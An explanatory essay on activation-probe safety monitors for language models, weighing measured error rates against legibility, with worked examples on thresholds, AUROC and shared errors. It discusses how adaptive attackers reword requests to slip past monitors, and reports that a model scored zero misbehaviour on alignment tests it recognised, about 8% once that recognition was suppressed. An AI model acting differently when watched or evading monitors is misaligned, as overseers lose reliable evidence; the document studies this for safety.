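# Accuracy and legibility in safety monitors that read a model's activations

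## How a monitor reads activations, and what makes one legible

An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal computations as input and outputs a risk score. Developers use these monitors to detect misuse, such as a user seeking help with a chemical weapon or a network break-in, and misbehaviour by the model itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that screens every exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google has added them to production versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a human response.

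The usual alternative to an activation monitor is a text monitor, a classifier or language model that judges only the visible text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats the two as the common ways to monitor one AI system with another. Activation monitors need far less computation, because the monitored model has already done most of it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple one needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a text classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

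The monitor's output, however, is only a number. A person who wants to know why a conversation scored 0.97 may find nothing inside the monitor that explains the score, in which case one opaque system is being used to monitor another. Whether that matters depends on what a person should be able to read in a monitor and how many errors legible monitors make.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector using earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. Activations are the vectors the model computes at each layer for each token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector, or 655,360 numbers per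 token.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which the model already computes to produce its next word. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear probes in 2016 to study what the intermediate layers of a network represent, and safety teams later adopted probes as monitors.

The simplest version is the linear probe:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each activation value times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

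In an invented example, a token's activation vector is x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and bias b = −1.5. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 1.6, 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 2.7. Adding b gives 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is about 0.77. For another token with x = (0.5, 1.0, 0.5), the same weights and bias give −1.0 before the sigmoid and about 0.27 after it. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

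### Training on labelled examples

Training sets the monitor's weights using examples labelled harmful (1) or harmless (0), and leaves the monitored model unchanged. Suppose the token that scored 0.77 came from a harmful conversation. The error is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, and each weight changes by the step size times the error times the matching activation value. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to about (0.85, −0.52, 1.21), b rises slightly, and the same token now scores 0.79. Repeating this over many thousands of examples produces weights that separate the two groups as well as a weighted sum can.

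In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe in full how they built such a probe. They wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o invent situations and write user messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. In early versions of the data, words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed which category a message belonged to, so the team used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove those examples. Then they ran the remaining messages through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activations at layer 31 of 80, and trained probes on them. They chose that layer by comparing probes from different layers on held-out examples.

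A label usually covers a whole exchange, but a live monitor has to score every token as it arrives. If two conversations share the same innocent opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pulls the opening's score towards 0.5, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues address this by giving most weight in training to the tokens the probe already scores highest for harm, so a low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the training loss.

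In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each conversation into chunks, one per request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. This gave them just over a million labelled chunks for training. In matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels located harmful requests and replies much better than probes trained on one label per conversation, but were slightly worse at ranking whole conversations.

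The monitor then combines its per-token scores into one verdict, using a rule called the aggregation. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, their mean is 0.3 and their maximum is 0.9, so an alarm set at 0.5 would sound under the maximum but not the mean.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Someone has to set a threshold, and the monitor flags any case that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it doesn't flag. For a given monitor, lowering the threshold can reduce the miss rate, but it also raises the false positive rate.

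Alfano and colleagues tested the monitor they built for Reflection AI's Beam model on 2,828 conversations with harmful content and 3,454 without. At a strict threshold, it flagged 0.98% of the harmless conversations but missed 19.8% of the harmful ones, about 560. At a looser threshold, it missed 5.9% of the harmful ones, or 168, but flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones.

The loose threshold looks better on this test set than it would in ordinary traffic, because harmful conversations make up nearly half of the test set and would be rare in ordinary traffic. If a service had a million harmless conversations and a hundred harmful ones, and the same rates held, the strict threshold would catch 80 of the harmful ones and raise 9,800 false alarms. The loose threshold would catch 94 and raise 54,400 false alarms, so catching 14 more harmful conversations would require about 44,600 more interruptions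 or reviews.

The rates might also change on other data. At the looser threshold, the same monitor flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset, but about 19% of the harmless conversations from Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking AI systems (a small sample, with a wide margin of error). A false positive rate is therefore specific to both a threshold and a population of cases. It can change a lot under distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on.

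Researchers often prefer AUROC, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. If three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

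A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every harmful case when few false alarms are allowed. If six of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 94 score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.94. But an operator who can tolerate only five false alarms per hundred harmless cases must set the threshold above at least one of those six, and therefore above every harmful case, so the monitor catches nothing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. A probe for detecting when an AI agent would carry out instructions planted by an attacker reached an AUROC of 0.922, but it detected none of 38 positive cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. The sample was small, two short of the minimum that Gao had set in advance. McKenzie and colleagues found a less extreme version of the same problem. Their probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across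 test datasets, but the best of them detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

A monitor's error rate also depends on what counts as one case. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a harmless task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. Gao uses this calculation to argue for stating error rates per task, since an alarm interrupts the task.

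### From simple monitors to complex ones

Activation monitors differ mainly in what they do with the activations between input and score.

- A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation values.
- An attention probe learns two sets of weights, one that scores each token and one that determines how much each token counts towards the verdict.
- A multi-layer neural probe passes the activations through intermediate steps that are not weighted sums, so that the same value can raise the risk score in one combination and lower it in another.
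- A monitor made from retrained final layers reuses the end of the monitored model itself, trained further to detect harm, as in the work of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

Developers also add memory to monitors. Alfano and colleagues' monitor is a neural probe that carries a running state from token to token, so each score depends on the conversation so far. It has 349,697 trainable parameters, far fewer than a language model but still far too many for anyone to read through.

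### Four meanings of "legible"

"Readable" has several meanings, and a monitor can be readable in one sense but not another, so this list is not a single ranking from readable to unreadable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that machine learning researchers were calling models interpretable without defining the word, which covered several distinct ideas. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's outputs without necessarily describing the mechanism. Applying these distinctions to safety monitors, and adding one from the practice of testing them, gives four senses of "readable".

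**A person can reproduce the calculation.** Lipton calls this simulatability, meaning that someone could take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a judgement, and researchers who want a simulatable model usually limit its size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which uses Lipton's terms, caps the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

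**The inputs have names.** A doctor can follow a rule about patients with blood pressure over 150 because "blood pressure" has a meaning outside the model. Lipton calls this decomposability, the requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation, and notes that it rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Even when inputs have names, their weights can be misread. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

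**People can explain a single verdict without understanding the whole monitor.** McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated as high-stakes a message from someone who had gone out through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. When they deleted "emergency", the verdict flipped. This explains the false alarm reasonably well, and nobody had to interpret the probe's weights. They could also show which tokens had driven a score. In a message about a signal jammer, "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more attention to milder words such as "research" and "purposes", and rated the message low-stakes. Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible but wrong, especially when someone has tuned them to satisfy the people asking.

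**The training data, threshold and tests are on record.** Gao proposes a "contract" with eight entries: what the monitor predicts, what information was available to a rival monitor at the same moment, what counts as the same case (so that no case used in training reappears in calibration or testing), when the score arrives relative to the action, what unit alarms are counted per, what the monitor was compared with, how the threshold was set, and what resources the monitor needs to run. Gao's method needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms at or below 5%. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so the method did not set a threshold.

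Records can also reveal faults that inspecting the weights would not. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training data and their test data, and they acknowledge that their probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes rather than a broader concept. The record also offers some reassurance, because human annotators largely agreed with the labels.

Lipton also describes a kind of transparency that concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a standard linear model converges to a single solution, which is generally not possible for a deep network. This is an advantage of linear models and probably contributes to their good reputation, but it gives no information about what the finished monitor responds to.

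A monitor is fully legible if a person can say what it responds to and why it gave a particular verdict. People can measure an opaque monitor's error rates, but nobody can explain its verdicts by inspecting it, even if its documentation is excellent.

### Why a linear probe is not automatically legible

A linear probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 values per layer has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights. Cunningham and colleagues use these dimensions in their compute estimate. The probe uses the same formula as the three-number example, and a computer can reproduce any score exactly, but a person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 52 hours to score a single token.

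None of the 188,416 weights corresponds to a named concept, because the activation values themselves have no names. This is a bigger obstacle to legibility than the number of weights. A probe on one layer of the same model has 4,096 weights, and a person could check one token's score in a little over an hour. They would learn that value 2,017 contributed 0.03, but not what value 2,017 stands for. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a few active features out of many, are an attempt to supply named concepts. The individual weights are also hard to interpret for the reason behind Lipton's flu example. Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so training can divide a signal among them in many ways, and the sign of any one weight may mean very little.

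A linear monitor can also be larger than a nonlinear one. McKenzie and colleagues' nonlinear attention probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and has 16,384 weights, in two sets of 8,192, which is less than a tenth as many as the all-layer linear probe has. Lipton had already argued that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

So a linear probe on raw activations uses simple arithmetic, but there is too much of it for a person to follow, and the inputs have no names. Explaining a single verdict takes an outside experiment, such as deleting a word from the text, and the same kind of experiment would work on a more complex monitor. How well the probe is documented depends on its developer, not its formula. Cutting the probe down would make it easier to check, but when Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on fewer layers, more attacks got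 through.

Developers can document a monitor of any design. The other three senses of legibility restrict the design or require extra work on each alarm. Which of the four should a safety monitor have to meet, and how many more misses and false alarms would be acceptable in exchange?

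## The case for judging a monitor by its measured errors

One answer is that developers should have to document a monitor's training data, threshold and tests, but should accept no extra misses or false alarms to make it legible in any other way. The argument is short:

1. A monitor leaves people exposed when it misses an attack, and burdens them when it flags something harmless.
2. Developers can count both kinds of error on labelled cases.
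3. A monitor that makes fewer errors therefore protects people better, whether or not anyone can read it.

Being able to explain why a monitor missed an attack doesn't help the person hurt by that attack. The explanation might help an engineer prevent the next miss, but that improvement will then appear in the repaired monitor's measured errors. People who favor judging monitors by those errors can therefore accept that legibility is useful, while objecting to crediting it twice, once for the errors it prevents and again for its own sake.

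One monitor clearly makes fewer errors than another only when it does at least as well on both missed attacks and false alarms. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each additional attack caught. In the earlier choice between two thresholds, catching 14 more harmful conversations meant about 44,600 more false alarms. Choosing between them is a judgement about harm, and reading the monitor's weights wouldn't help with it.

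### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has been a standard mood stabiliser for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The justification for both drugs is that patients who take them do better. Some bioethicists defend opaque diagnostic software on the same grounds. They argue that careful testing is a better guide than a good explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete, and that choosing a less accurate tool because it is simpler means more missed diagnoses.

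Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't.

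The medical argument requires regulators to approve a system only for the specific task on which it has proved accurate, developers to compare it with existing practice in prospective trials, and someone to keep auditing it afterwards. By that standard, a monitor's good results on questions about chemical weapons are no reason to trust it on network break-ins. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), found a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. A monitor that blocks users by itself seems closer to those autonomous algorithms than a monitor that alerts a reviewer does.

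The analogy is weakest where attackers are involved, because they adapt to a detector, while a tumour doesn't change its appearance when a hospital buys a new scanner. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data arise independently of what the data miner does, which is false in spam, fraud and intrusion detection. In those fields, a classifier's performance can fall quickly after deployment as adversaries learn to defeat it.

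There are exceptions even in medicine. Two widely used chlamydia tests in Sweden targeted the same stretch of DNA, and a variant that lacked it spread because infected people tested negative and went untreated. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate of about 8,000 missed cases in 2006. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* reports that investigators noticed an unexpected 25% fall in cases in one county, reran samples with a test for a different gene, and found that 13% were positive only on the second test.

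Malaria parasites in Ethiopia have done something similar. Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, estimated that the standard rapid test would miss 9.7% of cases, well above the 5% at which the World Health Organization advises a country to change tests. (Testing probably didn't create these parasites. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found them circulating before the tests were in wide use.)

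The Swedish case partly supports both sides. Measurement exposed the failure, which nobody had predicted by studying how the tests worked. But the manufacturers could fix their tests by adding a second target because they knew which DNA the old tests detected, and nobody knows which features of the activations an opaque monitor relies on. The bacteria also needed several years of chance mutation, whereas a person attacking a chatbot can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon.

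### Interpretability on trial

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for measurement after spending years trying to make neural networks readable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they explain why completely reverse-engineering networks is no longer their main goal. They now want to judge each project by its results on a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks progress towards something that matters for safety. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when those fail.

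The team's main regret concerns sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. They judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a few active features. These scores improved, but nobody could say how useful a better score was. They learned more from trying the features on real tasks. For example, they had predicted that a monitor built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

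Researchers whom Nanda supervised had a similar experience. They wanted the readable features to outperform ordinary probes, and several times thought they did, but the advantage disappeared whenever the researchers put more work into the probes. Such a comparison needs the best simple alternative as a baseline, tuned as carefully as the favoured method. Otherwise, a legible monitor can look good because the baseline is weak. Nanda has since told 80,000 Hours that he is "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

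Judging a monitor by its errors is compatible with trying to understand the model. Nanda and colleagues count an explanation as progress if it yields a prediction that an experiment could refute, and they still rate sparse autoencoders highly for finding things nobody was looking for. A critic replies in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* that understanding and measured performance don't coexist as goals in practice, because the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, even if it explained nothing. The critic may well be right about research, where a method can take years to become useful, but this is a much weaker reason to protect today's users with a monitor that makes more mistakes.

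### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a monitor catches every one of n test attacks. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean run is

(1 − p)^n

A monitor with a miss rate of 1% would catch 299 attacks in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. A developer whose monitor catches all 299 test attacks can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. More generally, after n tests without a miss, the upper limit p on the miss rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% thus takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. The same calculation gives the 59 harmless cases that Gao's method needs to certify a false positive rate of 5%. One miss in 300 tests raises the upper limit from about 1%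 to about 1.6%.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it (for n above 30) to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule puts the upper limit on its risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so 167 patients were far too few to show that the new agent was as safe.

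They also warn that the upper limit is not always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit of 3/13,000 as the false positive rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder. An estimate that also used expert knowledge of the test gave about 5%. Similarly, an operator who assumes the worst about a monitor's false alarm rate will take real alarms less seriously than they deserve.

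A rate below 1% also offers less protection than it seems to when attackers can retry. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the same problem for harmful outputs from language models, where risk grows with the number of queries. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, even if it never does so during testing, and uses the riskiest queries to predict the risk across a much larger number.

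*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) paraphrased each of 309 queries 25 times and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 to forecast the risk from the rest. The forecasts were reliable, but both portions came from the same pool, whereas the earlier work depends on future queries resembling past ones.

### Three hundred attacks, ten ideas

The 3/n rule has the same weakness. It holds only if the tests are independent draws from the attacks the monitor will face, which is rarely true in security.

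Suppose a tester writes 300 attacks by rewording each of ten techniques 30 times, and the monitor responds the same way to every rewording of a technique. The tester then has only ten independent results. If the monitor catches all ten techniques, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below 26%. Similarly, if 20 skilled teams each spend a week attacking a monitor and all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such teams would succeed.

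An adaptive attacker causes a worse problem, because there is no longer a fixed miss rate to estimate. If one prompt style in 200 slips past the monitor, a tester who samples styles at random will measure a miss rate of 0.5%. An attacker who finds that style will use it every time, and the same monitor will miss all of that person's attacks. Developers can allow for this by letting testers see the monitor's responses and adapt, but the measured rate still depends on who the testers were and how much time they had.

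Distribution shift can make measured error rates misleading even without an attacker. The false positive rate that Alfano and colleagues measured, for example, jumped from one outside dataset to another. Sometimes the test itself causes the shift. Nanda and colleagues report that Anthropic measured a misbehaviour rate of zero when it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The suppression might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt it. More tests of the same kind would not have corrected the original result, though they would have made it look more certain.

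### The failures nobody imagined

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the general form of the main objection, which is that nobody can list every situation in which a system may fail at a complex task. They distinguish uncertainty, which statistics can quantify, from incompleteness, where part of the problem is missing from the specification. The 3/n rule addresses uncertainty, but it doesn't cover a kind of attack that is missing from the test set, and an explanation might expose that gap.

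Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt some systems from the need for interpretability, either because errors have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem well enough and validated the system in real use. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of their examples. A misuse monitor would be harder to exempt, since its errors can be serious and the misuse it must detect keeps changing.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arguing that interpretation could predict failures before any test reveals them. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that produces masculine words might represent "doctor" or "male", and no test drawn from the same text could distinguish the two. Someone who looked inside the model and saw the two concepts entangled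 would know to try a sentence about a female doctor. Lee and colleagues hope that better methods will make this possible. They rate four common families of methods, and none currently produces claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

But a person reading a legible monitor may not imagine the failure either. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a false clue, such as a hospital tag pasted onto X-rays, and checked whether explanations revealed this. In a study with 200 participants, no explanation method helped people who hadn't been warned about possible false clues. Only one method helped those who had been warned, and only when the clue was visible in the image. These explanations were added to opaque models, however, so a monitor that is readable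 by design might do better.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested models that people really could read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used two or eight named features. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients could better anticipate its predictions. But when the model badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct it, apparently because they had too much to look at.

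The disadvantage almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out that those apartments were unusual, and people also caught more mistakes when they made their own estimate first. The participants were members of the public, and a security engineer with a week to work on the problem might do much better. Still, the participants needed someone to tell them where to look, and nobody can do that for an attack that no one has imagined.

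The objection does show that a low measured error rate doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch attacks nobody imagined. But choosing a legible monitor that is less accurate on familiar attacks is justified only if it catches enough additional unimagined ones to make up for its extra misses. Suppose the opaque monitor misses 2% of familiar attacks and the legible one misses 6%, and that one attack in ten is of a kind nobody tested. The legible monitor misses fewer attacks overall only if its miss rate on the untested kind is more than 36 percentage points lower. To find out, someone would have to devise new attacks after both monitors were finished and count how many each one missed.

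## The case for requiring a monitor people can read

In that example, the legible monitor missed three times as many familiar attacks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks such a loss of accuracy is usually avoidable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accurate models have to be hard to read. She argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models from the start, instead of buying opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. If the same is true of monitors, developers who deploy an opaque one give up the ability to check it for little or no gain in accuracy.

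### Explanations that fit the scores but not the model

An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that the imitation can't be perfect, or nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which.

Even an imitation that predicts every score correctly may misstate how the original works. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could use race to predict the scores of a model that never uses it. COMPAS may still be unfair,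 but ProPublica's model couldn't show which inputs COMPAS uses.

The same thing could happen with a monitor. Suppose an engineer fits a list of words to a monitor's scores and finds that "synthesis" seems to account for most of its false alarms. The monitor might instead be responding to the formal style of chemistry papers, where "synthesis" is a common word. If so, adding training examples with "synthesis" in casual sentences wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

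This objection has less force against experiments on the monitor itself. When McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency" from the message about exit doors and the verdict flipped, they learned something about their actual probe rather than an imitation of it. But such a test can show which word mattered without showing how the probe used it. Explanations of image classifiers can have the same gap. Rudin describes a classifier whose "saliency map", a picture of the regions that influenced it, looked essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

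### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

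A computer found those rules. The program, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays on the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of the answers on a 130-question form contain a typing error, the chance of at least one error on the form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

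Rudin explains results like this one with the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Limited data can't single out one best model, so many models have close to the best accuracy. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some complicated models that a simpler one can approximate closely, and the simpler one then belongs to the set too. An accurate simple model is therefore likely in such cases but not guaranteed, and finding it can be computationally hard.

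Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect is strongest when outcomes are noisy. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after release, and no model can predict the difference from the records. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, which leads analysts to prefer simpler ones. It also leaves more models with roughly equal accuracy.

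Her strongest practical evidence comes from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. But because power engineers could read the simple models, they noticed problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. Since the benefit was better predictions, even someone who judges models only by their errors could value it.

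Rudin also cites a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her team instead entered a readable model that adds up separate contributions from a person's credit history. It performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, reports that she cited the contest again in a conference talk this year.

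Other comparisons have found readable models less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested four families of black-box models on real datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable additive model. They then built predictors only from explanations of the black boxes, and the best of these reached 0.895. They conclude that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's position, because people can keep the accurate model and lose little of what a readable one would have shown them.

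That conclusion seems too strong. The gap of 0.017 is small, and the study didn't include optimised rule lists like the one that matched COMPAS. The best explanations also reproduced only about four-fifths of the variation in the black boxes' scores, so they could still contain many of the misstatements that worry Rudin. Selbæk and Hammer say that their numbers don't settle questions of auditing or contesting decisions.

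The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes similarly mixed evidence. Across 16 classification tasks from drug research, the best opaque method beat the main readable one by less than five percentage points of accuracy on average. A study of public-policy problems found no direct trade-off, but also found that readable models weren't inherently easier to explain. Calling the trade-off a myth is therefore an overstatement, although readable models often lose little accuracy on data like these.

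### An opaque monitor on an opaque model

Developers use monitors because they can't anticipate everything a language model will do. If they can't anticipate the monitor's failures either, the model and the monitor may fail on the same inputs, and developers can't tell in advance which ones.

How much this matters depends on whether the failures coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors. The share of cases that both get wrong is

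p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that, of all harmful requests, a model complies with 10% and a monitor fails to flag 5%. If the two failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. With a correlation of 0.28, the figure rises to 2.3%. In the worst case, the model complies with every request the monitor misses, and 5% get past both.

The 0.28 correlation between probes' errors comes from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 open models judge the same factual claims, and compared the models' written answers with linear probes on their activations. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims according to their written answers, and 9.1% according to the probes. The probes did better only because each was more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Pairing models from different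 families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both were wrong.

These shared errors can be hard to notice. If a probe labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, a computer can detect the contradiction without knowing which claim is correct. But if two probes both label the true claim false and the false claim true, checking for contradictions and disagreements can't distinguish them from two probes that are right. The problem may also be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

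The experiment tested pairs of models on factual claims, whereas a misuse monitor reads the activations of the model it checks. This could produce a higher correlation, because if the model doesn't recognise a coded request as dangerous, its activations may contain little for any monitor to detect.

However, a legible monitor that reads the same activations has the same weakness. A person reading its rule could notice that no condition covers coded requests only if they thought of coded requests. Concern about shared blind spots is a good reason to want a more accurate monitor, or a second one that doesn't depend on the same activations, but a weaker reason to insist that either be readable.

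### Checking, contesting and changing a rule

A company's policy staff decide what its monitor should flag, but if the monitor is opaque, they can check their decision only by looking at examples. A written rule would let them check the criterion itself. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge and that many judges may not know this, though a transparent model would show it to them at once. Similarly, a biosecurity specialist might read a monitor's rule and see that it flags any mention of a pathogen alongside laboratory equipment, with no exception for vaccine research.

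The specialist could then add the exception by editing the rule. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor whose rules people can change without retraining anything. However, the detector that identifies the elements named in those rules is a trained classifier.

Critics object that people can game a rule they can read. Rudin answers that a system people can game is probably badly designed, since actions that improve a credit score ought to make someone more creditworthy. This answer holds for borrowers who pay off their debts, but an attacker who rewords a request to avoid a rule is no less dangerous afterwards. An operator could show the rule to auditors and hide it from users, but users would then lose the ability to challenge a mistake, one of the benefits that advocates of legibility promise.

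The moral argument for that ability is that people lose some control over their own lives when an opaque system makes an important decision about them and they can't challenge it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which tells people how to get a better result next time. A researcher whose account a monitor has wrongly suspended needs information for contesting the suspension, because advice on how to phrase future questions would imply that the suspension was deserved.

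The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in advocating for themselves. Critics reply that such a right would hold algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions meet, and that ordinary people couldn't use most explanations. Huang and Grote avoid part of this dispute because the information they have in mind need not describe a model's internal logic and could instead be a counterfactual, such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview".

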